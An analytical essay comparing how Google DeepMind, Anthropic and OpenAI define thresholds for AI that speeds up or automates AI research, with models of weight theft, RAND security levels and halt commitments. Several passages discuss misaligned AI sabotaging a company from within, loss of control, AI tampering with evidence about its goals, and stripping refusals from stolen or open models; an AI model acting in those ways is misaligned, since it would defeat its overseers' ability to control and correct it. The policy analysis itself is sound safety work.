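Suppose a leading laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and four other actors might get hold of its model. A state laboratory has 500 researchers and half the leading laboratory's chips. A company, perhaps one that rents out data centres, has the same number of chips as the state laboratory but only 20 researchers. A skilled group has 100 researchers but a thousandth of the leading laboratory's chips. An individual has a home computer and no training in the field.

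The stolen model is either an uplift model, which does 90% of research work ten times faster than people, or an autonomous model, which does all of the work. The uplift model multiplies labour by 5.3 if people do the rest. The calculation assumes that the autonomous model ends any shortage of labour. The table shows how fast each actor could do research, as a percentage of the leading laboratory's current pace. It uses the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour weight of 0.4. These values make compute a severe limit.

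| Actor | Before the theft | With the uplift model | With the autonomous model | Better warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 50% | 74% | 83% | Uplift |
| Company with chips but few researchers | 5% | 20% | 83% | Autonomy |
| Skilled group with few chips | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Uplift, if either |
| Individual | 0% | 0% | Close to 0% | Neither |

The state laboratory gets most of the possible benefit from the uplift model, so a company that waited until a model met the autonomy criterion would protect its weights too late. The company with few researchers gains much more from the autonomous model, which lets its 20 people match the state laboratory because only chips now limit them both.

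If compute is such a tight limit, the skilled group hardly benefits from either model. Under the more generous square-root rule, the uplift model would raise the group's pace from 1% to 2.3% of the leader's. The group might do more harm by modifying the stolen model than by trying to build a better one, since removing a model's refusals takes far fewer chips than training its successor.

An individual with the autonomous model could run AI researchers cheaply. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the 500,000 tokens that Chan, Winter and colleagues equate with a day of human research would cost $2.50. A newer model might cost much more, and terabytes of weights would not fit on a home computer, but the main obstacle would be paying for experiments. The danger from an individual therefore lies mostly in what the model can do without further research. *Open-weight models*,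 a list of research by Epoch AI, includes an example. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 each. A threshold for hacking would give a better warning of such attacks than either research criterion.

Chinese AI developers fall between the state laboratory and the skilled group. According to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them are staying there to work. Chinese developers who stole an uplift model would therefore have plenty of researchers for it to speed up. China's best models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, which suggests that the table may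 exaggerate how much a chip shortage holds back a skilled team. However, 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers could not have kept up without American help, so their progress doesn't show what they could do with only their own chips.

### DeepMind's reasons for levels 3 and 4

Google recommends security level 4 for automation because anyone with the model and enough computing power could soon build far stronger models. This reasoning fits the company in the table, which has the chips and lacks only the researchers. It also explains why Google accepts the "substantial innovation costs" of such security.

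Google recommends only level 3 for acceleration because someone who steals the weights does not get the workflows built around the model. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had already recommended level 3, and its explanation did not mention workflows.

Google recommends only level 2+ security at its biological and chemical weapons threshold, partly because the people such a model would help most, those with few or moderate resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning reveals a problem with level 3 for an uplift model, because the actor who gains most from that model is also one of the most capable thieves. The state laboratory could call on an intelligence service, while level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 3 would still help against the company, since RAND says it should withstand industrial espionage, but the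 company gains much less from the model.

Level 4 has a similar gap. It should stop the standard operations of leading state groups, which they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. But a state might well use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model that could replace a laboratory's researchers, and only level 5 is meant to withstand those operations.

### Whether a thief could copy the workflow

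Some parts of a research workflow are much easier to copy than others. The easiest is the agent software, often called a harness, which lets a model edit files, run programs and react to the results. One harness, OpenCode, is free for anyone to download. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, says that developers train models inside harnesses such as OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. If so, much of a model's skill with these tools is in its weights, and a thief who steals the weights gets that skill too.

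Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer a practical test of which workflows are widely available, because their users must build a workflow without the leading companies' internal systems. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. So the workflow for ordinary software work is already widely available. AI research needs more, including private test sets, tools for running thousands of experiments, and records of which approaches the company has tried and why they failed.

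These parts are harder to take because they aren't all in one place, but they are also harder to guard. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind AI progress) identifies 44 ways they could leak. The security specialists and others RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. An employee might say too much at a conference, or a visitor might see a screen. These methods are also valuable, since RAND cites an estimate that they halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

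The workflow argument is therefore weakest for a state laboratory, the thief who matters most at the acceleration level. It has its own tools and staff to adapt them, and it could use a stolen model to help write what was missing. The argument is stronger for the company with 20 researchers, which would have to build a research system almost from nothing. Google doesn't make this distinction. If it did, it would have more reason to recommend level 4 for acceleration too.

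### What each security level requires

RAND gives each level a benchmark, which is an example of a system that would probably meet the level's goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also needs everything from the levels below.

| Level | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, multifactor login, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every sensitive interaction, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
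| SL3 | Software that lets people use the weights without easily copying them, approval by more than one person, a programme against insiders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

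The limit on outgoing data, a level 4 measure, can protect weights even after an attacker gets in. Copying two terabytes of weights over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits were effective and whether a company could impose them without seriously harming legitimate work. Some also thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

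Google doesn't state in its framework which RAND level it has reached, only that its security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends. In *Security*, an undated presentation published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories' current levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Keeping weights there would fall short of RAND's benchmark for level 2. The claim may be out of date, and outsiders have little information with which to check it.

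Level 5 is still at the planning stage. RAND expected it to need help from national security agencies, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They want security rules designed for AI data centres and for keeping researchers productive, which would address the most common complaint about strict protection.

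Recent cases give some idea of the threat from insiders. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports the arrest in early October 2026 of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. In January, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Both cases concern information rather than weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented them. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, says he is 90% sure that Chinese spies work at each of them. He has not proved this, but his broader complaint that AI companies vet their staff far less than defence contractors do is plausible.

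### Starting early

A good trigger for security has to come well before the danger, because the protection takes a long time to build. RAND warned in 2024 that some of the higher-level measures could take years, and in 2026 it singled out buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks as needing planning well ahead. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also acknowledged that the necessary security would take time to build. This favours uplift as the trigger, since a model will usually make researchers faster before it can replace them.

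Uplift also shortens the time available to build security. Suppose a company needs three years to reach level 4 and expects to automate its research in three years. If AI doubles the pace of progress, automation arrives after 18 months, but the builders and the officials who vet staff work no faster. The company would then have its most valuable model when the security work was only half done.

A company that is late to secure its models can't make up for the delay afterwards, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The break-in can also come before the model is dangerous. RAND notes that most of the sophisticated groups that break into networks go undetected for years. A group that gets in before the company has anything worth a major operation may still be there when the company trains a model that can do research.

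Google's acceleration level, as worded, comes too late to serve as this trigger. A forecast of uplift, or the alert that Google sets below the level, would be better. Google could start the slow work at that point and finish the measures that most hamper researchers only as automation gets closer.

### What strict security costs and what it misses

The main argument against starting early is that strict security slows research. RAND says level 4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Protecting know-how at the same level could mean dividing researchers into compartments and restricting their travel and communication. Safety researchers, like everyone else, would lose access and colleagues. If the companies that accept these restrictions fall behind those that don't, the most capable model may end up at a less careful company.

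One company's security also does little good by itself, which Google DeepMind calls a "collective-action problem". Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 67%. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 59%. If all five reduce their own risk to 5%, it falls to 23%. In practice the models aren't equally dangerous, so protecting the most capable one reduces the risk more than this example suggests, at least until the others catch up.

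Abilities can also spread without anyone stealing a model's weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that the aim is to learn from a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

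A company can prevent much of this by keeping its best research model for internal use, so that outsiders can't collect its answers. That would protect an autonomous model better than any limit on copying its weights. But the public would know less about what the company's AI can do, and the company would give up the income from selling access.

### How far behind open models are

Open models can spread without being stolen. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall ability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

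The four-month estimate of open models' lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for hacking. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI research. The best closed models for that work may be unreleased, which would make the real lag longer.

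Developers can watch for misuse of closed models and ban the users responsible, but they can't do this with open models. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its servers, leading closed models rejected its requests because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the company used open ones.

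If open models keep following this closely, strict security for a research model might delay its spread by only four to eight months. After that, the company with chips but few researchers could download an autonomous model instead of stealing one. So short a delay may not justify years of work and slower research.

The delay would be more useful if AI had already sped up research. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory whose AI does all of the work ten times faster than people makes progress 3.2 times as fast, so in four months it would make as much progress as it previously made in about 13. It could use part of that lead for safety work before others had a comparable model.

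The lead could also grow or shrink. If the leading companies doubled their pace for a year and open developers didn't speed up, a four-month gap would grow to 16 months of progress at the old pace, and the weights would be far more tempting to steal. If open developers sped up just as much, they would cover the original gap in two months instead of four. Whether security at the leading companies delays the spread of dangerous models by much therefore depends partly on how much open models speed up research elsewhere. A threshold based on one company's own progress doesn't measure that.

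## Anthropic's thresholds: joined, separated and joined again

Anthropic also judges AI research partly by its own progress, but it combines the two criteria that Google separates. In October 2024 a model could meet Anthropic's threshold either by automating research or by accelerating it. In March 2025 the company gave each ability its own threshold, and in February 2026 it combined them again. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, lists the changes up to version 3.4.

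| Version | Automation | Acceleration | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Can dramatically accelerate effective scaling (growth in effective compute) | Either one |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | AI R&D-4: can fully automate entry-level AI research | AI R&D-5: can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Two thresholds |
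| 3.4 (July 2026) | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The pace of AI progress doubles, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | Either one |

### From one threshold to two

The first version of the policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not trigger safeguards by itself. In the same update the company added its threshold for AI research. It feared that a model that significantly advanced AI development could bring new risks faster than anyone could evaluate them, and thought such a model might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

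The two ways of meeting that first threshold required very different abilities. Junior researchers mostly run experiments that someone else has chosen, so a model could replace a junior researcher without being able to speed up the whole field much. Yet either ability would have triggered the same safeguards.

Anthropic split the threshold in 2025 to clarify which abilities needed stronger safeguards than ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. At AI R&D-4, the company was mainly worried about loss of control, and it had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with harmful aims and explained how it had reduced them. In May 2025 it also decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders. One reason was that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal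 the weights.

### Opus 4.6 and a threshold that was hard to rule out

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can do a junior researcher's job. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic responded by writing the safety case anyway. It had practised in 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it kept that promise with Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. The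 same approach would be much harder to justify if the threshold called for strict security measures.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR published both the original review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update.

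### The 2026 threshold

Version 3.0 replaced both of the 2025 thresholds two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. Under the current wording, automation means AI could substitute for Anthropic's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The cost condition is looser than Google's, but the required ability is far beyond AI R&D-4, which required AI to substitute for only one junior employee. Anthropic made this change while it was struggling to rule out the lower threshold.

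The timing looks bad, but Anthropic did not entirely drop the concern behind AI R&D-4. Its new policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers sabotage inside AI companies. A model with only a "moderate" ability to act alone and deceive can meet this threshold if people rely on the model heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company has since raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

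Anthropic also took several attempts to define the acceleration test. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1, in April, that it meant the pace of AI progress.

The policy now includes an example in which, in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. A large gain in researchers' productivity could therefore fall well short of doubling progress. Under the square-root rule, a team that became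 five times as productive would improve algorithms about 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

In version 3.4, Anthropic sets three conditions:

- the company observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models;
- it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips;
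- if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic added a further restriction in July 2026. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that the pace of progress would halve without AI, but AI keeps it level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown and the help from AI might keep cancelling out. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

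That makes sense if the danger is runaway speed, but it leaves out an important case if the danger is loss of control. A company that needs AI for half of its progress depends heavily on AI even if its overall rate of progress never rises.

### What "either/or" does

An either/or threshold applies to a company that reaches dangerous research by one route while still far from the other. This has already mattered at Anthropic. METR found in October 2026 that human researchers were still in control there, so a threshold for automation alone would have given no warning as the pace of progress approached a doubling.

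Either route is enough to cross such a threshold, so a company that wants to stay below it has to rule out both. In practice, the result depends mostly on the more likely route. If assessors thought there was a 5% chance that AI could replace the staff and a 40% chance that progress had doubled, the chance that the threshold was met would be between 40% and 45%, so the automation test would hardly affect the result.

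The criterion that AI would meet first has probably changed since 2024. AI was likely to replace one entry-level researcher before it dramatically sped up research, but it is likely to replace the entire research staff only after doing so. In both versions of the threshold, meeting either criterion is enough, but Anthropic has in effect moved from a test of automation to a test of speed.

The combined threshold's name, "Automated R&D", is also misleading, because a company can meet the threshold while people still take part in every project. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, explained that this did not mean AI could already improve itself without people.

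A more practical drawback is that the threshold can be crossed only once. If AI crosses it by accelerating research, the policy requires nothing further when AI later becomes able to replace every researcher, even though automation has its own dangers. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may add earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards. It could also add a later one for full automation, which would in effect separate the two criteria again.

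### From a doubling without AI to 1.97 with it

Even when Anthropic reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, AI could still be making researchers several times as productive or speeding up progress by half. One model could also be far above the trend, perhaps because of an unusually large training run, if the faster pace didn't last.

Anthropic has reached the same verdict twice, for different reasons. With Claude Mythos Preview in April, the trend in capabilities may have become more than twice as steep, but the company attributed the gains to human advances. By August, it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued, but that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two.

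The August 2026 Risk Report covered models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its speed. The company rated the risk from automated research "low". According to the commentary on the report, it was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to tell strong models apart. It therefore relied on trends and the judgement of its staff.

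In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. METR's outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports part of this complaint. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

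At that rate, a year brings 1.97 years of ordinary progress, about eleven days short of the two years that Anthropic requires. No one can measure AI progress that precisely. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. That judgement is reasonable, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm it.

Later estimates were similar. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a speed-up of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7x from the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. The first figure is a lower bound, so it does not exclude a doubling. METR's October assessment, which included unreleased models, gave a higher estimate of about 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express.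 The public could not have seen this trend clearly, because released models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection to METR's figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off gain, and the estimate falls to about 1.4x after adjusting for that. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest pushback she has seen, but also gives a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one Anthropic left unredacted. He may well be right, but readers can't check this because of the redactions.

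Even with an agreed pace, Anthropic's first condition can be hard to apply. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has then made it 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic requires comparisons with both the old pace and the pace without AI, and progress has doubled only relative to the old pace. However, Anthropic's second condition allows other causes to contribute to the doubling, which suggests that the company did not intend such a strict reading.

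Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and the October findings and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading and the stricter one are both defensible, so the wording gives the company a good deal of freedom over when to declare the threshold met.

### Meeting the threshold in advance

Anthropic changed its public position over fifteen days, in successive versions of the documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and added that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold.

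A day before the final version, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes as variants of the same underlying model. The company judged in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

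The two verdicts are compatible, because one concerns a released model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. But they show that a system card is poorly suited to a threshold based on the pace of progress. A card can show whether a model could replace researchers, but that pace has to be measured across a company, over many months and several models.

Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording improves on Google's "has been used" because it lets the company prepare before the acceleration arrives. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it kept out of METR's public assessment.

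### What Anthropic has to do once it has met the threshold

The consequences have become less strict since 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry:

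| Area | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Complete ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that even state-backed thieves would gain little, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Insiders | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble | Controls that even the chief executive cannot easily get around |
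| The AI itself | Regular assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies | Strong evidence that models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the chance that AI has tampered with it |

Anthropic's recommendations for preventing theft apply to acceleration as well as automation, so they are stricter than Google's, which set level 3 for acceleration. But Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. Its own plan requires it only to finish research projects on security, not to reach a particular level of it.

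Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, cites the loss of unilateral commitments as one reason to doubt its intentions. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. These show that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but they don't bind it to do so again.

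The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in one case. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the AI research threshold. In November, however, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected rate of progress, without naming any model that had crossed it. The policy does not make clear whether such a declaration triggers the commitment.

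Anthropic had already begun work on some safeguards, launching its security research projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, which it compared with the efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The system is useful protection against misuse by customers, but it has little to do with AI research inside the company.

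None of the planned safeguards limits the speed of research. In its November filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company did not expect that Claude could safely build future generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

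On 30 November Amodei announced a more direct measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues.

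Two weeks is a short wait, and researchers can keep using older models during it. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October, roughly one every month to six weeks. At that rate, researchers could still use each new model for at least two weeks after a 14-day wait before its successor was ready. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, which would probably have kept each of those models out of capability research until the next one had finished training.

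## OpenAI's and other developers' thresholds

OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches its top research threshold, it will halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. This is a stronger promise than Google or Anthropic has made about its own top threshold. OpenAI's threshold comes from the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The first version grouped AI research under "Model Autonomy", along with the abilities to act alone for long periods and to replicate. OpenAI then made AI self-improvement a separate category because it saw a distinct danger in a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities that would be hard to track. It moved the other two abilities to a list of risks it was still studying.

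| Level | What the model must do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security for this level |

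### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's High threshold is an uplift criterion defined by reference to a job. A model meets it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable engineer would. Anthropic's 2024 threshold also referred to a job, but its criterion was whether AI could take over the work of a junior researcher.

If an assistant adds as much labour as the researcher already provides, labour doubles, but the pace of research would rise by only about 40% under the square-root rule and 25% under the stricter formula with an elasticity of 0.5. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold well before the doubling of AI progress in Anthropic's threshold.

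OpenAI's fixed baseline has an advantage over Google's "historical rates" because it doesn't rise as AI tools improve. But the baseline gets harder to apply each year. Researchers who joined after 2024 have no earlier output at OpenAI to compare with, and those who joined before may not remember how long their work used to take.

The definition of High also covers some AI that replaces engineers, because AI that can assist like a mid-career engineer can probably replace one. If a company used such a model to employ fewer engineers, its research output might hardly change, even though the model had the ability described in the definition.

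### Two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as "fully automated AI R&D", but a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is being a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is causing a "generational" improvement, such as the one from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

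The lagging indicator measures speed, so a model could meet it while people were still doing part of the research. With a fixed supply of chips, the square-root rule requires 25 times the labour to make research five times faster. AI that worked a hundred times faster than people could supply this by doing 97% of the work. People would do the other 3% at human speed, which would take about three-quarters of the time on each project. The researchers would be as busy as before, so it would be odd to call their work fully automated.

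With more chips, people could keep a larger share of the work. If the company also had 2.5 times as much compute for experiments, ten times the labour would be enough, and AI could supply that by doing 91% of the work. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count a speed-up that came partly from extra chips. The requirement that the model "cause" the improvement suggests it would not, but OpenAI compares the pace only with 2024, when it had fewer chips. Anthropic avoids this problem by also comparing the pace with what it would expect without AI.

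AI could also do all the research without reaching Critical. An AI team that matched the researchers it replaced, at the same speed and cost, would meet Google's automation level and Anthropic's test for replacing its staff, but neither of OpenAI's indicators. This leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because AI could replace everyone doing the research without triggering a halt.

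If compute is a tight limit, a fivefold speed-up on the same chips may be impossible, no matter how much labour AI supplies. OpenAI would then depend on the leading indicator, but OpenAI gives no test for what counts as superhuman.

### Security at High and a halt at Critical

At the High threshold, OpenAI lists only security controls for self-improvement, but for hacking it also lists safeguards against misaligned AI before any large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, suggests that the self-improvement threshold should trigger these safeguards too. That would make sense, because a model that helps every researcher has access to a lot of the company's code and experiments.

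The analysis also criticises the security standard for relying on general principles, such as multi-factor authentication and giving people no more access than they need, without specifying which attackers the controls should stop. Google and Anthropic at least refer to RAND's levels, but neither promises to reach them.

OpenAI's response to High is light because the threshold serves mainly as an early milestone, a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. This is a reasonable use of an uplift criterion, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much progress is enough.

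The halt at Critical is a much firmer commitment, though OpenAI can end it without any outside body agreeing that the safeguards are adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's response to a Critical rating for hacking gives some idea of how a halt might work. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days later some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

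The pause was costly, and OpenAI used it to add real protections, including stronger isolation and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But the company defined many of these protections only once it had a model near the threshold. It also restricted particular workloads rather than stopping all work on Astra. A halt at the research threshold might also cover only some work.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The 2025 analysis describes the clause as good in principle, but expresses doubt that OpenAI would meet its conditions.

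The reasoning behind this clause works better for weapons than for AI research. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters protect the public less than they did. But a rival's poorly controlled research model does not make OpenAI's own model safer to use, and the danger is greater if two companies might lose control of their AI than if only one might.

### Whether the lagging indicator comes too late

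In May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI judges its own models. Its main objection is that the lagging indicator would allow about three years' worth of progress before development stopped.

This estimate assumes that "several months" means six, and that the pace of progress jumps immediately to five times normal and stays there. Six months at that pace would bring 2.5 years of progress, so three years is slightly too high on those assumptions. At four weeks per generation, the company would have produced six new generations of models and be halfway through a seventh.

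The result depends a lot on what "several" means. If OpenAI waited only three months, it would have made 15 months of progress. It would have to wait a little over seven months to make three years of progress.

However, a sudden jump is a generous assumption. Suppose the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year. The average would be three times normal, so the company would make three years of progress before the pace reached the required level. Another six months at that pace would bring the total to 5.5 years. The critique is therefore right that the lagging indicator comes late, and it may understate how late.

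OpenAI's best reply is that it doesn't have to wait. The leading indicator may come first, and the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. These provisions help if the company is willing to act on an uncertain forecast. But the explicit instruction to halt applies only once a model reaches the threshold, and the leading indicator may not come early, since a superhuman research scientist would already be better at the job than anyone in the company.

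The critique contrasts OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up with the doubling in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI promises to halt development at its threshold, while Anthropic does not promise to stop whenever progress doubles. OpenAI's threshold may be higher partly because a company would be reluctant to stop at a doubling. A better policy might require strong safeguards on internal use at a doubling and a halt at a higher threshold, though one still well below several months at five times the normal pace.

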